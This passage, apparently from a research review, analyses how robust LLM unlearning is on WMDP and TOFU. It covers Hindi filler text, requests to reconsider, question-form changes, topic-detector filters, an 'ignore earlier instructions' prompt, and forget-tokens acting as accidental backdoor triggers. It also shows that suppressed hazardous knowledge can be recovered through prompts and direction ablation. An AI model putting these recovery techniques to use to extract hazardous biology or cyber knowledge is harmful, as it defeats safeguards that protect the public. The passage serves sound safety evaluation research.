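| RR | 58.5% | 32.4% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 32.3% |
| RMU | 53.3% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| RMU+LAT | 50.1% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| TAR | 49.6% | 27.1% | 29.5% | 28.9% | 31.0% |
| GradDiff | 45.6% | 27.4% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 24.8% |
| RepNoise | 37.2% | 25.3% | 24.6% | 26.8% | 24.7% |

Only ELM recovers forgotten answers when unrelated text comes first. TAR gained two to four points from each filler, and a second TAR model behaved similarly, so there may be a small real effect. RMU on Zephyr scored 30.2% without filler, 30.7% with Hindi filler and 33.4% with Latin filler. The Latin gain is the largest among about twenty variants that Jang and colleagues tried on that model, and it did not appear on Llama, so chance is enough to explain it.

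The flat scores at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about unlearning. A model that scores 37% on general questions has lost so much ability that it might fail the biology questions for that reason alone. Jang and colleagues make this point about TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU+LAT. The results for PB&J, RR and RMU are more informative, because those models kept more of their general ability and their scores still stayed flat with every filler.

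Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust removal of knowledge, but their prompts can't establish that. Doshi and Stickland restored the same Zephyr model's score by fine-tuning it on generic web text, so a little further training recovered knowledge that filler text did not.

### What the internal states contain

The probes give some idea of where in the model the answers are lost. A probe is a small classifier, trained here to predict which of the four options is correct from the model's internal state. Jang and colleagues trained probes on each layer of the original Zephyr, the RMU version and the ELM version, with and without Hindi filler.

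With RMU, the probes found nothing useful at any layer, as Li and colleagues had reported when they introduced the method. With ELM, the probes could recover the answer when the Hindi text came first, so the internal state, the letter probabilities and the written reply all improved.

This doesn't fit well with one of the paper's conclusions, that ELM suppresses knowledge "at the output level". If the model worked out the answer and suppressed it only at the output, a probe would find it in the internal state with or without the filler. Instead, the filler changes whether the answer appears there. Another passage in the paper says the suppression happens in the internal states, which fits the data better. It also fits the way Gandikota and colleagues built ELM. They added small weight matrices, called low-rank adapters, to the early layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's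 factual knowledge. Suppression there would leave the later layers without the information they need to produce the answer.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence of erasure. On the plain questions alone, the probes of the ELM model would have supported the conclusion that the knowledge was gone, but putting one paragraph of Hindi before the questions was enough to overturn it.

### What changed nothing, and the keyword account

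Like removing jargon, most of the other prompt changes recovered almost nothing, even with ELM. Zephyr scored 28.8% when variables replaced technical terms, compared with 30.2% for the original wording, and between 28.8% and 32.8% across ten translations. On four other ELM models, replacing terms with variables or translating into Farsi, German or Korean changed the score by between minus five and plus two points. Only the conversational wording on the base Llama model stands out among the rewordings.

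The filler results are evidence against a simple keyword account, in which ELM taught the model a list of technical terms and any one of them triggers the block. The filler prompts contain every technical term in the original questions, yet the forgotten answers return. The jargon-free questions are weaker evidence against this account because their answer options kept the technical terms.

The behavior ELM trained into the model must depend on more of the prompt than single words. It might depend on the proportion of the text that is on the forgotten topic, which 200 words of unrelated Hindi would lower. It might also depend on how the prompt begins, or on how far into the prompt the question comes.

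The translation results are weaker evidence because neither Jang and colleagues nor Doshi and Stickland give scores for the original models on translated questions. French and German are a better test than Hindi because the original Zephyr probably handles both reasonably well. ELM stayed at 29.6% in French and 29.0% in German.

### The questions that RMU still answers

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr was right on 39% of the questions it answered. On the others, its most probable letter was no more accurate than guessing. Jang and colleagues read the 39% as support for the idea that unlearning blocks the output but leaves the knowledge in place.

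One explanation is that the block missed some questions. The model answered about 470 of the 1,273 questions and got about 182 right. Guessing would have given about 118 correct answers. If the block had missed all 470 questions and left the knowledge intact, the score should have been close to 313, based on the original model's average rate. The result instead fits a model that guessed on about two thirds of those questions and kept its knowledge on the other third, which is roughly one in eight of all the questions on the test. By contrast, the Zephyr model that Doshi and Stickland unlearned with LLMU did about as well as the original on the questions it answered, as expected from a block with gaps.

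The other explanation is that the 470 questions are easier. Some multiple-choice questions can be solved by elimination or with school biology, and a model never exposed to the material might also get 39% of them right. The unlearning may also not have targeted the knowledge they test. *SHRED* (2026) examined how well WMDP matches its forget set and found that many questions depend on knowledge that is older than the forget set or lies outside it. In a word-matching check, at least one key word from the correct answer appeared in the forget set for 92.9% of the biology questions, but many of those matches were incidental.

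The reworded questions provide a little evidence here. Across nearly twenty versions of the questions, the share that RMU answered with a letter ranged from 23% to 52%, but the number of correct answers beyond those expected from guessing stayed between two and seven per hundred questions. When the questions were translated into Hindi, the model answered half of them with a letter, but the extra answers were mostly guesses. So the model seems to have a small and fairly stable set of questions that it can answer, and changing the wording affects how often it guesses on the others. A detector that depended heavily on wording should have let through more correct answers in some versions than in others.

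It is still unclear why the model can answer that small set. To find out, a tester could give the same 470 questions to the original model and to a small model with little knowledge of biology. If the small model also scores about 39%, the questions are easy. If it scores 25%, RMU left some knowledge in place.

*Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, a model unlearned with RMU 62.5%, and one unlearned with NPO 94.2%. RMU therefore seems to make a model choose the apology when it is available and produce garbled text when it isn't. A model would often choose the apology whether it had lost the facts or a topic detector was blocking the answer, so these results don't show which happened.

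### Why Hindi?

Nobody has explained the Hindi effect. Jang and colleagues suggest only that future work should look at tokenisation, the splitting of text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. No one appears to have repeated the test on ELM since. The nearest later experiment is in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text. It put the same passage of unrelated news before 120 classification questions and 50 questions that called for a written answer. Because the passage never changes, the experiment cannot separate the effect of its language from the effect of its length.

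The filler's length in words is a poor explanation for its effect. The English filler is nearly twice as long as the Latin one, but the two had the same effect on Zephyr. The Hindi filler is only slightly longer than the English one but had almost three times the effect. Length in tokens is a more plausible explanation, because tokenisers built mostly on English text break Hindi script into many small pieces. As a result, 200 Hindi words may take up several times as many tokens as 170 English words.

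The question's position could matter because Gandikota and colleagues trained ELM on passages of at most 700 characters, so the forgotten topic appeared only near the start of a text. The English and Hindi fillers are each about 1,000 characters long, which pushes the question past that point. But position may not be the whole explanation, because placing five solved WMDP questions before the real one also pushed it further back and did not help ELM. Those examples were on the forgotten topic, though, and might have triggered the block themselves.

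The language of the unrelated text might also explain the effect. Hindi text might put the model in a state where changes learned from English passages have less effect, even though the question is in English. The tokens might matter too. Hindi script produces tokens that hardly ever occur in an English forget set, and a run of them could disrupt whatever pattern the block relies on. In that case, Bengali or Telugu script should work as well.

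An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one property of the filler at a time. The tester would keep the jargon question about worker bees and its four options unchanged. The filler would be one dull note about page layout, in four versions cut or extended to the same number of tokens. The table gives each explanation's prediction for a model that has unlearned beekeeping with ELM.

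| Filler before the question | If length in tokens or position matters | If the Hindi language matters | If unfamiliar tokens matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note in English | Answer returns | Answer stays lost | Answer stays lost |
| The note in Hindi, in Hindi script | Answer returns | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| The note in Hindi, in Latin letters | Answer returns | Answer returns | Answer mostly stays lost |
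| Hindi characters in random order | Answer returns | Answer stays lost | Answer returns |

Using the same note throughout also tests whether the filler's content matters, which the original fillers left open. The Hindi filler is a notice that it holds no information and should be replaced, while the English filler is a series of tiny stories. If the English translation of the note brought back forgotten answers as well as the Hindi version did, the content could be responsible, and the tester would need a different text of the same length to check.

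The tester can separate the effect of prompt length from that of the question's position by adding a prompt with the filler after the question. This keeps the prompt just as long but leaves the question at the start. *Lost in the Noise* found that models do worse when distracting text follows the question, apparently because they lose track of it. The tester should therefore also give every prompt to the original model and compare the two models prompt by prompt.

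None of this would take much computing. On Zephyr, Hindi and English filler differed by about 17 points, and 400 questions per version would be enough to detect a gap that large. Running the same prompts on a model unlearned with RMU would also show whether any of these properties affects a method that the original fillers did not affect.

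## Does the framing of the question or the course of a conversation matter?

Both can matter. Some unlearned models produce forgotten answers when a user asks them to reconsider, and several methods block a fact in one form of question but leave it available in another. Two methods from 2026 reportedly produce stable forgetting across formats, languages or framings, but their tests leave out some of the changes that brought answers back in other models.

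### Asking the model to reconsider

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B with gradient ascent and with NPO, each with and without extra training to protect general ability. They also included published RMU versions of both models. They tested the models on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP with forced-choice scoring.

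Each question had two rounds, and the second round took one of three forms. In one, the user asked the model to reconsider without hinting whether its answer was right. In another, if the answer was wrong, the user said so and asked for the right letter. The strictest form was the same, except that the model also could not repeat its first letter.

Barring a letter raises the score expected from guessing. A model that guesses at random gets 25% right in the first round. On the other 75%, it guesses again among the three remaining letters, which adds another 25 points. Guessing therefore scores 50%, so a result of 70% is 20 points above chance.

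| Model and method (biology) | First answer | After a request to reconsider (chance 25%) | Told it was wrong, first letter barred (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 75.7% |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 70.2% |
| Llama, NPO with retain-set training | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 53.8% |
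| Zephyr, original | 62.8% | 55.3% | 81.9% |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 24.9% | 28.9% | 71.6% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7% | 25.1% | 69.2% |
| Zephyr, NPO with retain-set training | 25.5% | 36.6% | 63.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1% | 29.2% | 55.8% |

Asking the model to reconsider is the clearest test, because the request gives no information about the answer and a user who doesn't know the answer could make it. For Llama unlearned with NPO and retain-set training, this request raised the share of knowledge remaining from about 1% to 69%, measured against the original model's score after the same request. The model changed its answer on 32.6% of the questions and its accuracy rose by 27.4 points, so at least five in six of the changes were from wrong to right.

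Zephyr gained much less from the request, but it recovered many correct answers when it was barred from choosing its first letter again. After gradient ascent, it correctly answered 62% of the questions it had first missed, compared with 33% for guessing. The original Zephyr correctly answered only 51% of the questions it had missed, but those were the hard ones, so the two figures aren't comparable.

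RMU's effect persisted in every version. With their first answer letter barred, the RMU models got 37% (Llama) and 35% (Zephyr) of their missed questions right, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They also responded less to the user. When told that its answer was wrong, the original Llama almost always changed it, but the RMU version did so only 18% of the time. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity, which may make a model look more thoroughly unlearned than it is.

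On cybersecurity, scores recovered by fewer points, partly because the original models knew less. Asking Llama with NPO to reconsider raised its score from 26.9% to 33.3%, compared with 40.9% for the original model. Even so, its margin over guessing reached about half of the original's.

### Why a second attempt helps

Pan and Wang suggest that the request may trigger extra reasoning that gets past a shallow block. But the models were instructed to reply with a single letter, which left no room to reason in writing.

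Another explanation is that unlearning made the models always choose the same letter. On cybersecurity, five of the six Zephyr versions unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO scored 26.57% in the first round. Models that answered every question with the same letter would get identical scores. A second message may weaken this tendency, and barring the letter removes it, so the model's knowledge then determines the choice.

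These failures also extended beyond biology. On MMLU, the gradient-ascent and NPO models scored between 23% and 30%, against 57% for the original Llama and 55% for the original Zephyr. A model that only detected biology should still answer questions about history or law as well as the original did. The recoveries are good evidence that the biology knowledge was still in the weights, but weak evidence that the models had learned to recognise biology. Running MMLU through the same second round would show whether scores on other subjects recover along with biology.

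Pan and Wang also strengthened the unlearning by raising the learning rate. This lowered the scores after the second round, but it also made the models almost stop changing their answers, whether the user said an answer was wrong or only asked the model to look again.

### Earlier turns in the conversation

In a separate experiment, Pan and Wang put five question-and-answer turns before the test question. In each turn, a simulated user asked a question, then confirmed the model's answer if it was right or gave the correct one if it was wrong. These earlier questions came from either the forgotten topic or MMLU sociology, and were either multiple-choice with four options or open-ended.

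The table shows the biology-unlearned models' results on WMDP biology and MMLU. The NPO models here were also penalised for drifting from the original model's behaviour on the retain set.

| Model and method | Test | No earlier turns | Biology, four options | Biology, open | Sociology, four options | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO | Biology | 25.8% | 33.0% | 32.4% | 33.4% | 30.6% |
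| Llama, NPO | MMLU | 28.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Zephyr, NPO | Biology | 25.0% | 35.0% | 24.8% | 26.1% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, NPO | MMLU | 23.6% | 28.3% | 23.3% | 26.2% | 23.1% |
| Llama, RMU | Biology | 27.2% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama, RMU | MMLU | 55.2% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | Biology | 31.0% | 25.3% | 26.5% | 29.9% | 30.0% |
| Zephyr, RMU | MMLU | 54.3% | 25.3% | 25.5% | 55.4% | 53.7% |

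The largest recovery in any biology run was ten points, for Zephyr with NPO after four-option biology questions. That is well above guessing, but only about a quarter of the knowledge the original Zephyr showed after the same turns. On cybersecurity, no gain reached five points.

Some of the recovery is unrelated to biology. Conversation turns with four-option sociology questions raised the Llama NPO model's biology score by 7.6 points and its MMLU score by 8.5, so they seem to have repaired general damage. Four-option turns also helped Zephyr more than open ones did, which suggests that seeing the format again matters. Five solved examples, given as a fixed block with no feedback, worked slightly better than the conversations and reached at most 37.9%.

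RMU behaved in the opposite way. After five biology turns, the RMU models' scores on MMLU fell from about 55% to between 23% and 25%, regardless of the earlier questions' form. After five sociology turns, their scores stayed the same or rose, so the conversation format did not cause the drop. Llama scored exactly 22.95% on MMLU after both kinds of biology turn and both kinds of cybersecurity turn, as it would if it chose the same letter every time.

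If a model had unlearned beekeeping this way, five questions about bees might be enough to spoil its next answer about jam or geography. Pan and Wang describe RMU's lower biology scores after biology turns as stronger forgetting, but the MMLU results point to a simpler explanation, which is that text on the forgotten topic disrupts whatever comes later in the conversation, including biology. A topic detector that responds to the whole prompt would have this effect.

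### The same fact asked for in another form

Pan and Wang used four-option test questions throughout. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested the same facts in different forms. They found a problem they call form-dependent bias, in which a method removes a fact in the form used for training but leaves it available in others.

Their benchmark, ORT (Out-of-distribution Robustness Testing), uses 200 well-known people as unlearning targets. Each method had its own kind of training text. Refusal training learned to decline direct questions about a person, while gradient ascent and NPO lowered the probability of ordinary prose about the person. Ye and colleagues then asked about each person in four forms. A bee fact shows the difference:

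- A direct question asks how many days a worker bee takes to develop, and the answer is "21".
- A fill-in-the-blank sentence reads "A worker bee takes ___ days to develop", and the answer is again "21".
- A multiple-choice question lists several numbers, and the answer is a letter.
- A spelling question asks for the answer one character at a time.

The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The figures below are relative drops in that probability for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, not accuracy points. The figure after each slash is the drop for people the model should still know about. Concept redirection is the remedy Ye and colleagues propose.

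| Form of the test | Refusal training | Gradient ascent | Concept redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58% / 48% | 42% / 8% | 71% / 3% |
| Fill in the blank | 34% / 29% | 49% / 21% | 60% / 8% |
| Multiple choice | 6% / 5% | 20% / 8% | 25% / 3% |
| Spelled answer | 19% / 14% | 15% / 4% | 29% / 2% |

Ye and colleagues describe two failure patterns. In the first, which they call cross-task transfer failure, the effect of unlearning shrinks as the test moves away from the training format. Refusal training is the clearest example, with its effect falling from 58% on direct questions to 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 6% on multiple choice. The second, unseen token generalisation failure, occurs when the answer consists of words or characters that the training never suppressed. Gradient ascent had lowered the probability of the answer but not of the letter "A", so its effect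 fell from 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions to 20% on multiple choice.

On direct questions, refusal training also cut the probability of correct answers about people the model should still know. The drop was 48%, almost as large as the 58% for the forgotten people. Much of the 58% therefore reflects a general reluctance to answer questions, and Ye and colleagues did see the model refuse unrelated ones.

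Guessing also makes the gap between question forms look larger than it is. A model that knows nothing about a person should give the correct answer to an open question a probability near zero, but it will still give the correct letter on a four-option question about 25%. If the multiple-choice questions had four options, gradient ascent removed about 31% of the knowledge above guessing on them, compared with the 49% drop on fill-in-the-blank questions, and refusal training removed about 9%. Correcting for guessing leaves the order of the two methods the same but brings gradient ascent closer to consistent forgetting across the two forms.

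Mistral-7B's results were similar on multiple choice, where gradient ascent lowered the probability by only 3%. On spelled answers, most of the effect was general damage, since the probability fell by 55% for people the model was meant to forget and by 42% for people it should still know.

### A cue in the question or a change in the answer

In one of the two kinds of form-dependent bias, the prompts differ but the answer is the same. The direct question and the fill-in-the-blank sentence about bees, for example, both have the answer "21". If unlearning blocks the answer to one and not the other, the cause must lie in the prompt, and the question format is a surface cue.

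Multiple choice changes more. The prompt looks different, the model has to produce a letter instead of a number, and the right number is among the options. The model only has to recognise it, which is easier than recalling it. A model might therefore answer correctly when its knowledge of a fact is partly weakened, even if the wording of the question played no role. The good results on trivia questions from the Harry Potter model that Lynch and colleagues tested are ambiguous in the same way.

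Asking the model to spell its answer is a cleaner comparison, because the fact requested and the content of the answer stay the same. With Llama, gradient ascent cut the probability by 42% on direct questions and only 15% on spelled answers. A topic detector seems an unlikely explanation, since both prompts name the person. Gradient ascent may instead have made particular words less likely while leaving the link between the person and the fact in place. But the instruction to spell also changes the prompt, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out an effect of prompt wording.

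Refusal training also did little to stop a model from answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) trained Zephyr-7B to refuse open questions about hazardous biology, but its accuracy on the WMDP biology test, where it answers with a letter, went from 63.7% to 64.8%.

### Redirecting the concept

Ye and colleagues argue that because people can ask about a person in endless ways, unlearning should act on the model's internal representation of that person, which stays the same however the question is worded. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), makes the model process one person's name as if it were another's.

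It relies on earlier findings about how language models recall facts. As a model reads a name, its internal state at the last piece of the name gathers information about who the person is, and later steps add facts about them. One layer turns a pattern of activations k into an output v by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. ROCR changes only W, in three steps:

1. It runs five sentences containing the name through the model and averages the activation patterns to get k.
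2. It calculates the output that would turn the forgotten person into the replacement:

   v_new = v_old + (h_replacement − h_forgotten)

Here each h is the model's average internal state for that person's name. The method changes W so that k now produces v_new, and restricts the change to directions that activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries do not use. Other subjects should therefore pass through almost unchanged.

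ROCR requires no training, and one edit took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for the slowest method. With Llama, ROCR lowered the probability of the right answer more than the other methods did in all four forms, and the probability for other people never dropped by more than 8%. Popular people worked best as replacements.

The results on multiple-choice questions are still poor. The probability of the correct letter fell by 24.5% on Llama, from 71% to 54%, and by 18.7% on Mistral. Even after allowing for guessing, well over half of Llama's knowledge remained accessible in this format.

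The method also produces false answers rather than ignorance. After Ye and colleagues redirected the novelist Stephen King to Donald Trump, the model answered that King's first novel was *The Art of the Deal*. A model never exposed to King might guess wrongly, but it would not systematically describe a different person.

The edit works as a hand-built topic detector. It acts when the name produces its usual activation pattern, and the rest of the network keeps whatever it knew about the person. A question that identified King only through the plot of one of his books might not produce that pattern. The experiments also covered only famous people, each with a single name to redirect, and a subject such as hazardous biology has no such name.

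### Methods that report stable forgetting

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* that their method, NSRU, stays stable when the prompt changes. For each question in the forget set, another language model writes a safe reply in advance. Training then makes that reply more probable and the original answer less probable, while preserving behaviour on the retain set. Like ROCR, NSRU restricts weight changes to directions that the retained material hardly uses.

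Penalising the original answer was essential. Without the penalty, the model closely imitated the safe replies but could still complete most of the original answer word for word when given its beginning (a score of 0.83, where 1 means full extraction). With the penalty, the score was zero.

Ju and colleagues tested other formats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The forget set consists of questions with written answers, so fill-in-the-blank and odd-one-out tests differed from the training format. The unlearned model gave the forgotten answers a probability close to zero on the fill-in-the-blank test. It scored 0.21 on the odd-one-out test, while models unlearned with the other five methods scored between 0.25 and 0.35.

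In this test, Ju and colleagues report multiple-choice scores for retained facts but not for forgotten ones, and multiple choice is the format in which Ye and colleagues found the most leakage. Ju and colleagues also give no scores for the original model, so we can't tell how much it knew in each format. On fill-in-the-blank questions about facts it was supposed to keep, the NSRU model gave the right answer a probability of only about 9%, which makes a value near zero on the forgotten facts less impressive.

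In a statistical test, the NSRU model also behaved differently from a model never exposed to the topic, with a p-value of about one in a million. This is unsurprising for a model trained to give prepared refusals, and it means that the stable results do not amount to real ignorance.

Unlearning with NSRU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 63.6% to 27.3%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by only about one point. To test language and framing, Ju and colleagues translated the WMDP questions into Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and separately presented them as a direct request, a role-play and an audit.

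| Test | Across translations | Highest score under any framing |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 24.4–24.7% | 26.6% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | No higher than English (27.2%) | 29.5% |

The best framing raised the share of knowledge left from about 11% to 23%, measured against the original Zephyr's 44.7% on plain cybersecurity questions. The other scores are near guessing. But Ju and colleagues ran these variants only on the NSRU model, not on the original Zephyr, so a low score in Russian could partly reflect Zephyr's weak Russian. They also kept the four-option format throughout and did not test the kind of follow-up turn that brought answers back in Pan and Wang's tests. Their comparison with RMU is also unreliable, because their RMU version of Zephyr scored 23% on MMLU, while Li and colleagues reported 57%.

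DUET, the method of Zhong and colleagues, prompts the original model to behave as if it had never heard of Harry Potter, then trains a copy, which doesn't see that instruction, to match the original's preferences for the first word of a reply. Training used only 100 questions about the books, without answers, and a similar number of ordinary questions. On a set of 500 questions, the overlap between Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's replies and the right answers fell from 40.0 to 6.0 on a scale of 0 to 100.

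Zhong and colleagues then added a prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions. Overlap rose from 4.5 to 37.6 for the teacher, whose forgetting depended on its instruction, but only from 6.0 to 7.3 for DUET. This confirms that the behaviour had moved into DUET's weights, but it is little evidence of whether the facts had gone, because DUET had no earlier instruction to ignore.

Changing the task is a harder test. Zhong and colleagues turned the questions into passages for the model to continue:

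| Model | Training form | Overlap on Harry Potter passages | Overlap on general passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 26.5 | 65.8 |
| Refusal training | Questions | 35.7 | 70.4 |
| DUET | Questions | 7.1 | 55.3 |
| DUET, second version | Statements to continue | 1.6 | 67.2 |

DUET's effect carried over from questions to passages far better than that of refusal training, which left the model completing more of the Harry Potter text than before. But DUET's reduction was smaller on passages (73%) than on questions (85%), and performance on general passages got worse too. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version on statements, with a matching instruction for the teacher. It did better than the first version on both counts, so the form of the training data still mattered. They ran both tests only on Harry Potter, not on WMDP.

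Zhong and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher's ability to judge from a question's meaning whether it concerns the forbidden subject. That would explain why 100 questions were enough to block 500, and why the effect survived a change of format. It also describes a topic detector, which is hard to avoid by changing the form of the question because it responds to meaning. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether a model that declines to answer still holds the knowledge.

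## What happens when the forgotten topic's terms appear in harmless questions?

Unlearned models often fail harmless questions that contain a term from the forgotten topic. A model that had only lost its facts about bees could still name the capital of France if one of the wrong options were the beekeeping term "capped brood", so these failures are evidence that the model is detecting the topic. This evidence matters most for RMU, because its forgetting held up under almost every rewording, filler text and follow-up turn. Some RMU models score close to chance on general knowledge questions when one of the options is a term from the forgotten topic.

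### What a simple filter can score

Benchmarks usually test the forget set and the retain set with separate questions, so a method can pass just by distinguishing the two. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a filter that unlearns nothing. The filter searches each question and reply in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, for the full names of the authors to be forgotten, and replaces the reply with an apology when it finds one. It blocked every question about those authors when they made up 1% or 5% of the set, and 99.7% when they made up 10%, missing one question that gave only an author's last name. It left all the other answers intact.

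Researchers trained a classifier to separate WMDP questions from MMLU questions and used it to decide which ones to block, leaving the weights of the underlying model, Zephyr-7B, unchanged. The biology score was 31.7%, against 31.2% for RMU. The filter did less damage to neighbouring subjects, with a virology score of 49.4%, compared with 25.9% under RMU and 52.4% for the original model. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on half of the test questions. When the researchers trained it on WMDP's forget-set and retain-set texts instead, it sorted the test questions no better than chance.

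A detector can also respond to something unrelated to the topic. ECO (Embedding-Corrupted Prompts) is an unlearning method that trains a classifier to recognise forget-set questions and then corrupts their embeddings. An early version seemed to separate WMDP questions from MMLU questions perfectly. But the testing software adds a line naming the subject before each question, and the MMLU subjects often included the word "college" while the WMDP subjects did not. When Thaker and colleagues removed that line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than random guessing.

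### Two questions in one prompt

A filter that sorts whole prompts should have trouble with a prompt that asks about both forgotten and retained material. Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should still know. In the bee example, this would be like asking how long a worker takes to develop and what the capital of Peru is in the same message. A model that had never been trained on the forgotten authors got the question about the forgotten author wrong and the other one right, as it should.

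When a prompt paired a question about a forgotten author with one about a remembered author, the unlearned models tended to treat both questions alike. One model, trained to prefer refusals on forget-set questions, refused both. ECO sometimes treated the whole prompt as harmless and answered both, revealing the forgotten name, but more often it treated the whole prompt as forbidden. Thaker and colleagues found that, for both methods, answers about the remembered authors matched the correct ones much less closely when the questions were paired than when they were asked alone.

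ECO contains a topic detector by design, so its results show how a detector behaves in this test. By contrast, gradient ascent's scores on the remembered authors were lower to begin with but hardly changed when a forgotten author appeared in the same prompt. This suggests general damage more than detection.

Largely the same team has since built BLUR (2025), a benchmark focused on the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should keep. Diamant and colleagues describe it as joining separate forget and retain questions in a single prompt. A model trained to refuse may decline the whole prompt because part of it is off limits, so a refusal doesn't show that unlearning disrupted what the model knows. Putting a term from the forgotten topic into a question that needs no knowledge of that topic avoids this problem.

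### A forgotten term among the wrong options

Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced a randomly chosen wrong option in each with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a term that appears often in WMDP's biology forget set. They dropped 265 questions containing "except" or "not", because the virus might have been an acceptable answer to those.

The change should make a question slightly easier, since one option is obviously out of place, and the original Zephyr's accuracy did generally rise. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU, to a level the researchers call near-random, and by almost 30% in college biology. RMU+LAT, which adds training meant to make the forgetting more robust, did worse than random guessing in every category they show.

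Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied this failure at greater length in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, first posted in January 2025 and later revised. They define retain-robustness as how well a method preserves the model's general knowledge and abilities when harmless questions happen to contain forget-tokens, without the user trying to get around the unlearning.

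They unlearned WMDP biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr with nine methods. Three were RMU, Adaptive RMU, which scales its push to the size of the model's internal state, and RSV (Random Steering Vector), which adds a random vector to that state. The other six came from pairing NPO, SimNPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO) with each of two ways of keeping the model's original behaviour on the retain set. The table labels these two ways KL and MSE, after the measures of difference they use. DPO here trains the model to prefer "I don't know".

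| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the virus's name as a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| RSV | 28.4% | 56.6% | 48.8% |
| NPO, KL | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% |
| NPO, MSE | 26.2% | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| DPO, KL | 27.1% | 53.7% | 40.8% |
| DPO, MSE | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% |
| SimNPO, KL | 26.8% | 55.9% | 33.3% |
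| SimNPO, MSE | 27.1% | 55.9% | 31.2% |

The nine methods have almost the same results in the first two columns, but the last column shows losses ranging from 11 to 35 points against the original model on the same altered questions. The RMU family did better than most of the preference methods, but RMU did much worse on other models. One term lowered its MMLU score from 60.3% to 34.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 58.2% to 27.2% on Mistral-7B.

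For RMU on Zephyr, Dang and colleagues measured a loss of about ten points, while Thaker and colleagues found a drop to near guessing. Dang and colleagues trained their own RMU model, and the strength of the training may explain the gap, since they found that accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as they pushed the internal state harder. The sample prompt in their appendix also gives the virus's name with the wrong number, so it isn't certain which form the models saw.

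A model could score low because it picks the inserted term as its answer or because the term disrupts its choice altogether. The term is always a wrong answer, so a model that always picked it would score zero. DPO with MSE scored 24.9%, about what guessing or always choosing the same letter would give, so disruption is the better explanation there. Picking the term may still contribute where a model scores below 25%, as RMU+LAT did.

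An odd-looking answer option might also confuse an unlearned model, whatever the option is about. To test this, Dang and colleagues took two-token phrases from the forget set and ranked them by how close each was in meaning to its source document. The closest phrases did the most harm, which oddness alone would not explain. Equally odd phrases from an unrelated subject, such as astronomy, would have been a stronger control.

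### Forget-tokens as accidental triggers

Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds doctored examples to a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a rare word, and then misbehaves. In their comparison, the developer does this unintentionally. The forget set serves as the doctored data, its tokens become the triggers, and the misbehaviour is whatever the method trains the model to do, which for RMU is to scramble its internal state. Training on the retain set then works as a partial defence, because it teaches the model to behave normally on everything else.

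The comparison explains why a harmless question can fail. The model has learned to link certain tokens to a disrupted state, and the link does not depend on what the question asks. If "brood" had become a trigger, it would disrupt the answer to a question containing it, whether the question was about bees, arithmetic or French cities.

Dang and colleagues also conclude that unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. False alarms alone don't show that, because a model could both lose the facts and acquire a trigger. Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence. For each layer, the researchers calculated the average difference between the internal states of the unlearned and original models on questions from the forget set, then removed the direction of that difference from the unlearned model. RMU's score on WMDP biology rose from 28.0% to 64.0%, almost level with the original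 model's 64.5%. All nine unlearning methods recovered to between 55% and 65%.

This test is limited to the laboratory because it requires the original model. But removing a direction can hardly add thousands of biology facts, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. With RMU, adversarially optimised prompts raised the same score only to 30.9%. A model can therefore still contain nearly all the answers even when none of a tester's prompts recovers them.

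### The theorem and its assumption

The paper supports the backdoor reading with a theorem about how much a forget-token changes the model's output. Let z be the model's internal state on a harmless question and z′ its state when the question contains a forget-token. The assumption is that the token adds random noise:

z′ = z + ε, where ε ~ N(0, ηI)

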